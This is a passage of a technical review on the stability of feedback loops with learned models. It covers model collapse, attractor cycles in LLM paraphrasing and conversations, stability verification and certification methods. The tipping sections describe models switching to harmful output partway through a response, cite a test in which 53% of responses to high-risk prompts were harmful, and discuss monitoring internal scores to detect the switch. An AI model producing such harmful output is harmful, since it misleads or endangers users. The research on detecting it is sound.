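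When the learning rate η is 0.05 and each learner has an influence of 1, the multiplier with eight learners is −0.89 and the equilibrium is stable. Adding a ninth learner changes the multiplier to −1.1, and the weights begin to alternate. With 14 learners the multiplier is −2.15, and Piliouras and Yu's simulation was chaotic, with irregular changes in both the weights and the prediction error. The irregularity remained when the learners estimated gradients from small samples. Halving the learning rate would raise the threshold to about 18 learners, but no fixed learning rate keeps the equilibrium stable for every number of learners.

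The proof establishes Li–Yorke chaos, which means that there is an uncountable set of starting points from which any two trajectories repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate. Such a set can be so thin that a random start almost never lands in it, so the theorem alone doesn't show that typical starts behave chaotically. The simulation suggests that they do at L = 14, but it uses the same equation, and Piliouras and Yu did not test the prediction on market data.

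### Training on generated data

A generative model can produce its own future training data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines model collapse as the gradual loss of performance when generative models train repeatedly on their own output. It attributes this decline mainly to the loss of information about the real data in each round of training.

A model that estimates only an average shows how this happens. It trains on n real measurements, each with variance s², so its estimate has an error variance of s²/n. It then generates n new measurements centered on its estimate, and the next model trains on those alone. Each generation adds another s²/n because no real measurements are available to correct the estimate. After 100 generations, the error variance is 100 times its original value.

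*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse does not occur if the generated data accumulate alongside the real data instead of replacing them. In the example, the newest batch at generation t makes up 1/t of the training set, so its random error adds s²/(nt²) to the error variance. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the error variance stays bounded however many generations follow.

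Although the error in this example stays bounded, the final estimate is still less accurate than the first one, which used only real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) makes the same point about accumulation in general, citing earlier work in which too much synthetic data left the final model worse than one trained only on real data. Adding fresh real measurements in every generation works better. If they make up a fraction q of each training set, past errors are multiplied by 1 − q in each generation, which gives the loop the restoring force it lacked.

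*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theorem by Dohmatob and colleagues in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it trains on more data. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a large-scale study of a single round of training, found that the right kind of synthetic data in the right proportion can bring substantial benefits, although textbook-style synthetic text did show signs of collapse.

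Collapse is also usually gradual. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) retrained the language model LLaMA-2 on its own output for ten generations, with five random seeds. All five runs approached a similar end state, with more regular word forms and less variety in sentence construction. Each generation's change was about 16% smaller than the last, and at that rate 95% of the total change would be complete by generation 17. Because the model approaches this attractor smoothly, an engineer could anticipate the collapse by comparing successive generations.

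### Paraphrases that alternate

A language model with frozen weights can also change its own inputs if each output becomes the next input. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to paraphrase a text, then paraphrase each result in turn, for 15 rounds. The paraphrases usually approached a two-step cycle, in which each version resembled the one two rounds earlier more than the one just before it.

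They tested eight models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families on 1,000 English sentences, and some on 400 Chinese ones. Their score is 1 minus the average edit distance between versions two rounds apart, where an edit distance of 0 means identical text. English scores ranged from 0.60 for Llama 3 70B to at least 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. A text that stopped changing would also score highly, so the evidence for a cycle comes from comparing all pairs of rounds, which showed that odd-numbered versions resembled one another, as did even-numbered ones.

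A likely reason is that paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, and the model increasingly produces phrasings to which it assigns high probability. When Wang and colleagues also gave the model the previous version and required a paraphrase that differed from both the current and previous versions, the loop shifted to a three-step cycle.

The two-step pattern persisted when the prompt changed, when the setup switched between four models, and when word choice was more random. Swapping words in 5% of the text after each round weakened the pattern, lowering its score from 0.77 to 0.62, but replacing words with synonyms had little effect. At each round, the program generated ten candidates and kept the most probable one, which probably strengthened the cycle. Choosing among the candidates at random reduced the periodicity.

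Longer texts seldom repeat exactly. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini repeatedly rewrite 450 paragraphs for 50 rounds, and verbatim repetition of a whole paragraph was uncommon. Each original sentence produced about 20 to 27 different versions on average. Whether texts converge also depends on the task. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025), repeated paraphrasing made texts more alike, while repeated negation with the same model kept them from settling.

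None of these experiments located a bifurcation. That would require varying a parameter, such as the randomness of word choice, in small steps until the cycle appeared or disappeared.

### Pushing a loop out of its attractor

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, measured how much inserted text it takes to permanently shift a model that reads its own outputs to a different pattern of output. The main experiments ran GPT-4o-mini for 30 steps, adding each output to a growing transcript. At a chosen step, the program inserted extra text, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). The program then grouped the texts into clusters and recorded which cluster each run ended in.

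Two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time, because the model's output is partly random. With 400 inserted tokens, this rose to about 67%. Ignoring the 35% baseline would therefore overstate the effect of the inserted tokens by about a factor of two.

The push was more likely to last when the loop kept more of its transcript. When the loop kept only the last 12,000 characters, a 400-token push moved it out of its original cluster until the end of the run in about 36% of cases. When it kept the whole transcript, a 400-token push did so in about 50% of cases, and a 1,500-token push in 75% to 80%. The transcript is part of the loop's state, so a developer who changes how much of it the loop keeps changes the dynamical system, even if the model stays the same.

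### Models in conversation

When two copies of a model talk to each other, each one's output becomes the other's input. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning and subtracted the average for the topic. When copies of the same model debated, their replies started in a region shared across models, then moved toward a region characteristic of that model. Repeated runs, and runs in which neither copy had to take a side, gave similar results.

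The paper also reports a separation score above 1 for every model, but this is weak evidence. The score divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the squared spread of one model's replies. The numerator includes the spread of both models, so the score can't fall below 1 even if their replies overlap completely. If both models have the same spread, complete overlap would give a score of 2, and four of the eight models scored below that.

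When different models debated, one often influenced the other more than it was influenced itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 drew its partners toward its own style, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano shifted easily toward its partner's style. Predicting where a conversation will end therefore requires knowing both models, just as the stability of a control loop depends on both plant and policy.

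Further training can change the end state. Ko and Geiping cite Anthropic's 2025 finding that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to symbols. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a secondhand summary of such tests, reports that other Claude models favor different topics, including consciousness for Sonnet 4 and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5.

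An Alignment Forum post, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, tested versions of OLMo, an open language model, saved at different points in training. After one stage of training on example conversations, all five test conversations fell into word-for-word loops. After the next stage, which trained the model on preferences between answers, the conversations were varied again. The conversations' long-run behavior changed with the weights, but the saved versions were too far apart in training to show whether the change was abrupt.

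### Committees and small changes

Some developers have several models discuss a question before making a recommendation. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026) found that small changes can lead these groups to different decisions. Removing the randomness from word choice did not eliminate this instability. The paper explicitly does not claim to prove deterministic chaos.

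That caution is justified because the largest Lyapunov exponent describes the growth of arbitrarily small differences, but the smallest possible change to a text is one token. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny numerical difference decides which one the model writes, and the conversation may then take another course. The split could come from a single boundary between two outcomes, like the one between the two phases of the one-neuron loop, rather than from continual exponential growth. Jones avoided the problem by feeding back averaged outputs, which can vary continuously.

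A deterministic loop with limited memory has a finite number of possible texts, so it must eventually repeat one and then cycle forever, though the cycle may be too long to observe. Such a loop therefore can't be chaotic in the strict sense.

*Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) tests reproducibility and stability separately in a committee of five agents that discusses which of three policies to choose over 20 rounds. The researchers first confirmed that they could replay the discussion exactly, then examined the effect of changing a token. A chaotic loop without noise also produces the same transcript from the same start, so exact replay is not evidence of stability.

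### A formula for tipping

A model's output can also change partway through a single response, because the model reads each token it has written before choosing the next. *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) derives a formula for when this happens in one simplified attention head, the component that lets a language model draw on earlier tokens.

The head represents each token as a vector. It averages the vectors so far, giving more weight to those with a large dot product with the latest token, and then writes the token whose vector has the largest dot product with this average. Let p be the vector of the prompt, g that of a "good" token and b that of a "bad" one. If the prompt favors g, the head writes g at first. It switches to b after about n* good tokens, where

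n* = exp(p·g − g·g) · [p·(g − b)] / [g·(b − g)]

The first bracket measures how strongly the prompt favors the good token. The second measures how much each good token adds to the bad token's score. Tipping requires the second bracket to be positive, so the vector b must be longer than g.

For p = (0.5, −0.6), g = (1, 0) and b = (1.02, 0.5), the formula gives n* ≈ 8.8, so the head outputs nine good tokens and then only bad ones. If the first coordinate of b is 1.01, the switch comes after 18 good tokens, and if it is 0.99, the switch never comes. A small change in training could therefore determine whether the output ever switches to bad tokens.

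The switch can't be predicted from the text alone, because the first nine tokens are identical. Inside the head, however, the good token's lead in score shrinks from 0.097 after the first good token to 0.002 after the eighth. A monitor with access to these scores could detect the approaching switch.

Johnson and Huo checked the formula only against a numerical calculation of the same head. The formula is exact, so the two had to agree. They did not take measurements from a real language model, which has many heads and layers.

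### Tests on language models

In a later paper, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, Johnson and Huo (2026) tested an approximate version of the formula on six small models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 million to 410 million parameters. They represented good and bad answers by averaging the model's internal vectors for six phrases of each kind. For a question about the Earth's shape, for instance, "round" was good and "flat" was bad.

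By their count, the formula was right in 16 of 18 combinations of model and prompt. Always predicting an immediate switch would have been right in 13, so the formula's advantage was three cases. Both errors involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat", whose vector was close to the one for "flat".

Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, extended the theory to many layers and added a model with 12 billion parameters. Without fitting any parameters to the individual models, they correctly classified tipping as immediate or delayed in 19 of 21 cases. This classification is easier than predicting the token at which the output tips. The test also used the model's current output to calculate which side of the boundary it was on, so it partly measured the present state. The models tested are much smaller and older than the leading models of 2026.

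### Has anyone forecast a transition in live use?

There seems to be no published case of anyone predicting this kind of transition in a live deployment before it happened. Johnson and Huo's 2026 paper compares its formula with an outside test of ChatGPT-4o, in which 53% of 1,200 responses to high-risk prompts were harmful. But the comparison came after the test and was only qualitative, because Johnson and Huo had no access to the model's internal vectors.

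A retraining loop would be a good place to try forecasting, because an operator can estimate its multiplier. In the single-number example, the lag-1 autocorrelation of successive predictions equals e if m varies only by independent noise. But a company that retrains monthly would have only 24 retrainings after two years. An estimate of −0.8 would then have a standard error of about 0.12, so the true value could still be close to the flip at −1. A slow drift in m would also distort the estimate.

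An experiment would measure e faster. The operator could raise the predictions slightly for one randomly chosen group, lower them slightly for another, and divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in predictions. This works for a lender whose customers respond independently, but not for a traffic forecast, because drivers in one group change the congestion that the other group faces. A traffic forecaster would have to vary the forecast for whole cities or whole days.

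## Why do the tools fail as systems grow, and what helps?

Most stability proofs for neural controllers cover plants with two to twelve state variables. None seems to exist for a walking robot that steers by camera, or for a chatbot and its users. Some questions about stability have no efficient general algorithm, and a state space with many dimensions is too large to search. Many feedback loops also lack reliable equations, a problem that faster computers can't solve.

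### What the complexity theorems prove

Deciding stability is NP-hard even when the controller is a single neuron. Blondel and Tsitsiklis (1997), in *Complexity of stability and controllability of elementary hybrid systems*, proved this for loops of the form

x(t+1) = A₀x(t) + u(t)·A₁x(t), with u(t) = ν(c·x(t))

The matrices A₀ and A₁ describe the plant, c holds the neuron's input weights, and ν is its response, which can be tanh or another S-shaped function. The question is whether every trajectory converges to zero. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect, no algorithm can always answer correctly in time polynomial in the length of the system's description. In these loops the action multiplies the state, as when a valve's opening sets the fraction of a tank that drains each minute. The theorem doesn't cover plants in which the action is added instead.

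The proof turns a logic puzzle into a control loop. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of n yes-or-no variables satisfies all m clauses. Part of the loop's state stores n + 2 signs and cycles through them, and each sign selects which of two matrices acts on the rest of the state. If the puzzle has a solution, some sequence of signs enlarges the state by a factor of m. Otherwise, no sequence enlarges the state by a factor of more than m − 1. Blondel and Tsitsiklis then scale the matrices so that a factor of m becomes growth and a factor of m − 1 becomes decay, which makes the loop unstable exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

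A puzzle with 100 variables and 430 clauses becomes a loop with about 43,600 state variables, so the theorem alone doesn't show that a quadrotor with 12 state variables is hard to analyze.

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every case correctly in finite time. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (1999), in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, proved that global stability is undecidable for systems of the form

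x(t+1) = σ(Ax(t))

where A is a square matrix of rational numbers and σ caps each coordinate at −1 and 1. As Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000) summarize the proof, such a system can simulate any computer program, in such a way that all trajectories converge only if the program halts from every possible configuration. No algorithm can decide whether a program does that.

*Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (Korda, 2021) extended the result to neural controllers. The saturation function can be written as σ(v) = ReLU(v + 1) − ReLU(v − 1) − 1, so a ReLU network can reproduce any saturated linear system. Global stability is therefore undecidable for linear plants with ReLU controllers.

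An algorithm can still confirm that a stable system is stable. Blondel and colleagues describe one that first checks that the eigenvalues of A lie inside the unit circle, then computes where the cube of all states between −1 and 1 ends up after one step, two steps and so on. Once the cube's image lies strictly inside the cube, no coordinate reaches its cap again, so the system is linear from then on and converges. In the earlier example, which replaces x with 0.5x + 2y and y with 0.5y and caps both at ±1, the image is strictly inside the cube after four steps.

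If A passes the eigenvalue test but some trajectory doesn't converge, the calculation runs forever, and no formula gives a time after which it is safe to stop. Searching for cycles at the same time doesn't solve the problem, because some of these systems have non-converging trajectories but no cycles.

### Why a worst case need not condemn a particular loop

These theorems concern algorithms that must handle every system in a class. A particular loop can still have a short proof, as the one-neuron loop does. Engineers also routinely work with NP-hard problems. The μ-analysis that favored the revised F/A-18 control law is NP-hard to compute exactly, as Blondel and Tsitsiklis note, so researchers looked for good approximations.

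Korda tested how often the worst case occurs by generating random linear plants with random ReLU controllers and searching for a quadratic Lyapunov function. The search certified every stable loop and none of the unstable ones. It took 59 seconds for 10 state variables and 500 neurons, and 46 seconds for 50 state variables and 10 neurons. With 50 state variables and 100 neurons, the software needed more than two hours just to set up the problem. Korda suggests that average difficulty may be a better guide than the worst case. However, every stable loop in this test had a quadratic Lyapunov function, the simplest kind, and loops with trained controllers may be harder to certify.

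A language model can also look for a proof tailored to one system. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) combined language models with automatic solvers and the proof checker Lean, which rejects any invalid step. Of 81 given certificates, the method verified 22 that the solvers alone had left unresolved.

A loop with few state variables can still be hard to analyze, and longer horizons make it harder. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) studied loops with four state variables, in which a ReLU network with at most four neurons per layer computes the next state. They asked whether any starting state in one box can reach another box within T steps. This problem is NP-complete if running time is measured against T itself, and NEXP-complete if it is measured against the number of digits in T. In the second case, no polynomial-time algorithm exists, whether or not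 P = NP. With no limit on T, the problem is undecidable.

The undecidability proof stores a program's entire memory in the base-4 digits of a state variable, using only the digits 1 and 3. A double-precision number holds about 26 such digits, and sensor noise would corrupt most of them, so no physical control loop could run the construction for long. But Bournez and colleagues also show that verification stays hard even with a margin of error. With six neurons per layer, the fixed-horizon problem remains NP-complete for tanh and other common networks even if the verifier may give either answer in borderline cases.

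### How the state space grows

A grid with 100 points along each axis has 100ⁿ points for n state variables. The table shows how long a computer would take to check every point at a billion points per second. The last column gives the largest number of regions into which a Lyapunov function V made of one layer of 50 ReLU units can divide the state space.

| State variables | Grid points | Time to check them | Regions for 50 ReLU units |
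|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 10 microseconds | 1,276 |
| 6 | 10¹² | 17 minutes | 18 million |
| 12 | 10²⁴ | 32 million years | 170 billion |

Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, who developed the Hyperlyve verifier, use these regions to make verification exact. Within each region, V is linear apart from a constant, so if V is positive at the corners, it is positive throughout. Their method is fast because it checks regions in parallel, but they also prove that verifying a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete. This means that a valid V may have no short proof, although an invalid one always has a counterexample that is quick to check.

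Other methods avoid a uniform grid but still slow down as dimensions are added. Branch and bound splits only the boxes that need it, but halving a box along every axis produces 4 parts in two dimensions and 4,096 in twelve. Wei and colleagues' faster verifier handled a robot arm with eight state variables, but they call very high-dimensional systems a fundamental challenge.

The sum-of-squares method has to find a matrix with C(n + d, d) rows for polynomials of degree 2d in n variables, where C counts combinations. The variables include the state, the action and every neuron's output at two successive steps, so a loop with 12 state variables, 4 actions and 100 neurons has 232 variables. The matrix then has 233 rows if the polynomials are quadratic and 27,261 if they have degree 4. Korda could handle hundreds of neurons because all the polynomials were quadratic.

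Continuation and Lyapunov exponent calculations scale better than methods that cover the whole state space because they follow only a curve or a few trajectories. For the same reason, they can miss attractors.

Published benchmarks understate the scaling problem. According to Cao and colleagues, standard test suites consist mostly of low-dimensional polynomial systems, chosen because solvers can handle them rather than for engineering need.

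### Loops without equations

Even a perfect verifier would need a model of the system being controlled, and such systems are often hard to model accurately. When a robot's foot hits the floor, its velocity changes almost instantly, by an amount that depends on friction and on how much the surfaces give. Small errors in a contact model can change whether the simulated foot sticks or slips. A camera image depends on the lighting and everything in view. No one has reliable equations for how a person will answer a chatbot.

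Engineers can sometimes set bounds on what they can't model, as Lin and colleagues did for the errors of the camera network on their taxiing aircraft. But unfamiliar weather could push the errors outside those bounds.

Bifurcation analysis also requires a parameter to vary. For a quadrotor, the payload or battery voltage is an obvious choice. A large language model has billions of weights, and its developer may change the prompt and the available tools at the same time. Position along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones can serve as the parameter for one update, but the next update will usually go in a different direction.

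The state of a language-model loop is also hard to track because it includes the whole transcript. Researchers compress it into a short list of numbers, such as the 384 that Ko and Geiping used for each reply, but two transcripts with the same numbers can lead to different continuations. Monitoring AC1 requires no equations, but the signal must settle around a steady value.

The networks in these proofs are also far smaller than those that now control robots. None in the 2026 reachability competition had more than a thousand neurons. The cruise controller has about 1,800 weights and reads five numbers. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024 that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, has 7 billion weights, and a single color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, from November 2026, is a newer model of the same general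 kind.

### Using the structure of large systems

Some large systems consist of many similar parts, so a verifier can check the parts separately and reuse the results. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) does this for vehicle platoons, drone formations and small power grids. In a platoon that mixes automated and human-driven cars, reusing local certificates cut verification time from 236 seconds to 61. This approach requires a system that divides into parts with well-understood connections, and a single robot's body may not divide that way.

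Monotone systems allow much larger savings. In a monotone system, if one state starts at or above another in every variable, it stays that way. The trajectories from the lowest and highest corners of a box therefore bracket every trajectory that starts in the box, however many dimensions it has. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) used this property to certify the safety of a population model with 1,000 state variables, using 151,001 samples in about nine minutes. For a network-structured system with 9,000 state variables, it needed only 9,007 samples.

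But few control loops are monotone. The one-neuron loop is monotone only for k up to 1. Above that, the loop can overshoot the target from a large error but not from a small one, so two trajectories can swap order. Requiring monotonicity would exclude the loop long before its flip at k = 2.

### Controllers that are stable by construction

An engineer can choose a network design that is stable for every setting of its weights, instead of training a controller and then trying to verify it. *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (Galimberti, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, 2024) describes such a design for plants that are already stable. Under the paper's usual definition of stability, a disturbance whose squared values have a finite sum must produce a motion with the same property, so the motion has to die out.

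The controller runs a model of the plant alongside the real one and subtracts the model's prediction from each measurement. The difference is the effect of outside disturbances, and a network M converts it into an action. If the model is exact, it already accounts for the controller's own actions, so M's output never returns to its input. With no feedback to amplify errors, the loop is stable whenever M is. Galimberti and colleagues also prove that every controller that keeps such a plant stable has this form.

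M can be a recurrent equilibrium network, a type of network with memory that can have contraction built in, so that its starting memory gradually stops mattering. A one-unit example is

m(t+1) = tanh(θ)·m(t) + input

The multiplier tanh(θ) lies between −1 and 1 for every θ, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust θ without constraints. The controller is stable even if training stops early, and no later update to its weights can move the loop across a stability boundary.

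This guarantee depends on the model of the plant. Suppose the plant is x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t) plus a disturbance, and the controller assumes a = 0.5 and sets u equal to the latest disturbance it infers. If a is 0.5, the loop is stable. If a drifts upward, the inferred disturbance includes an error of (a − 0.5)x, which restores the feedback that the design was meant to remove. The loop loses stability at a = 0.75, although the plant alone would stay stable up to a = 1. Galimberti and colleagues derive conditions under which a mismatch is small enough to be safe.

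A controller that responds only to disturbances can be hard to train, because most reinforcement learning relies on policies that respond directly to the state. Furieri, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *MAD*, address this by splitting the action into a magnitude and a direction:

u(t) = |M(t) + a(t)| · D(t)

M(t) is the output of a stable network that receives the disturbances, and a(t) is a signal that depends on the starting state and fades over time. D(t) can come from any neural network that takes the state as input, as long as the length of D(t) never exceeds 1, which keeps the action from being larger than the magnitude. If the disturbances die out, so do the magnitude and the action, and a stable plant comes to rest. In simulations, these policies performed as well as standard neural policies, including in situations outside their training.

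The MAD design can work without a model, but the policy can then no longer calculate the disturbances and has to rely on a(t). If a(t) shrinks by 5% at every step, less than 1% of the original effort is left after 100 steps, so the policy will barely respond to a gust that arrives then.

The plant must also be stable before the learned policy is attached. An upright pendulum and a hovering quadrotor are unstable, so an engineer must first stabilize them with another controller. If a heavier payload destabilizes that inner loop, the guarantee no longer applies. Stability also doesn't rule out large temporary motions, so a robot can still hit a wall on its way to the target.

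### Replacing proof with sampling

If a loop fails with probability p in each independent trial, it survives n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, an upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. A million trials without a failure give a limit of 3 in a million, the figure quoted for Li and colleagues' twelve-state quadrotor. The limit doesn't depend on the number of state variables, so it is the same for 500 as for two.

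The bound holds only for the distribution the trials came from. If some starting states are 1,000 times as common in service as they were in testing, the failure rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000. It also takes about three billion trials to show that a loop fails less than once in a billion runs, and any update to the policy means repeating them.

A proof can also establish a probability directly. Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, use a Lyapunov function V that falls on average, although noise can sometimes raise it. Suppose V falls on average throughout the region where it is below c, except at the target. Then a loop that starts at x₀ stays in the region and converges to the target with probability at least 1 − V(x₀)/c. If V(x₀) is a tenth of c, that probability is at least 90%. But the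 verifier still has to check the whole region. The method in *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) outperformed an earlier method for random systems but could handle only five dimensions.

Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, use sampling to estimate the worst case instead of an average. Given a Lyapunov function V, they look for the largest value of its rate of change in a region around the target, leaving out a small inner set that they assume a local analysis has already certified. If the largest value is negative, V falls everywhere. The procedure has four steps:

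1. Start many searches at random states. Each one climbs toward larger rates of change, with some random noise added to its steps.
2. Divide the results into blocks and keep only the largest value in each.
3. Fit an extreme-value distribution to these maxima. Its upper endpoint estimates the largest value anywhere in the region.
4. Repeat the fit on resampled data to obtain an upper confidence limit for the endpoint. Accept the region if the limit is negative and the distribution fits the data.

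On a two-dimensional oscillator with a known region of attraction, an exact sum-of-squares proof certified 95% of the region. SCORE certified 83% with the same V and 37% with its own simpler V.

The second test used linear systems of increasing size and allowed ten minutes per attempt.

| Method | Largest system accepted, in state variables |
|---|---|
| Two neural designs of V, checked by a solver | 2 |
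| A simpler neural V, checked by a solver | 10 |
| Sum of squares | 20 |
| SCORE | 500 |

The nominal confidence for the largest system was 99.99%, but this assumes the searches ran long enough to sample from their long-run distribution. Zanotta and colleagues have no general way to confirm that, so they call the certificate conditional. If the actual probability of some outcome differs from the assumed one by as much as one percentage point, the confidence could fall to 98.99%.

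High dimensions also make the endpoint harder to estimate. The endpoint equals μ − σ/ξ, where μ is the location of the fitted distribution, σ its scale and ξ its shape. According to the paper's theory, ξ is −2/N for an ordinary rounded peak in N dimensions. The endpoint is therefore one σ above μ in two dimensions and 250σ above μ in 500 dimensions, where ξ is −0.004. Estimating ξ as −0.005 in the 500-dimensional case would lower the endpoint by 50σ, which could turn a rejection into an acceptance.

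The 500-variable test was also easy to check by other means, because the system was linear and had no neural controller. Computing its eigenvalues would determine its stability in about a second. A harder test would use a nonlinear loop with a known hidden failure and measure how often SCORE accepts the loop.
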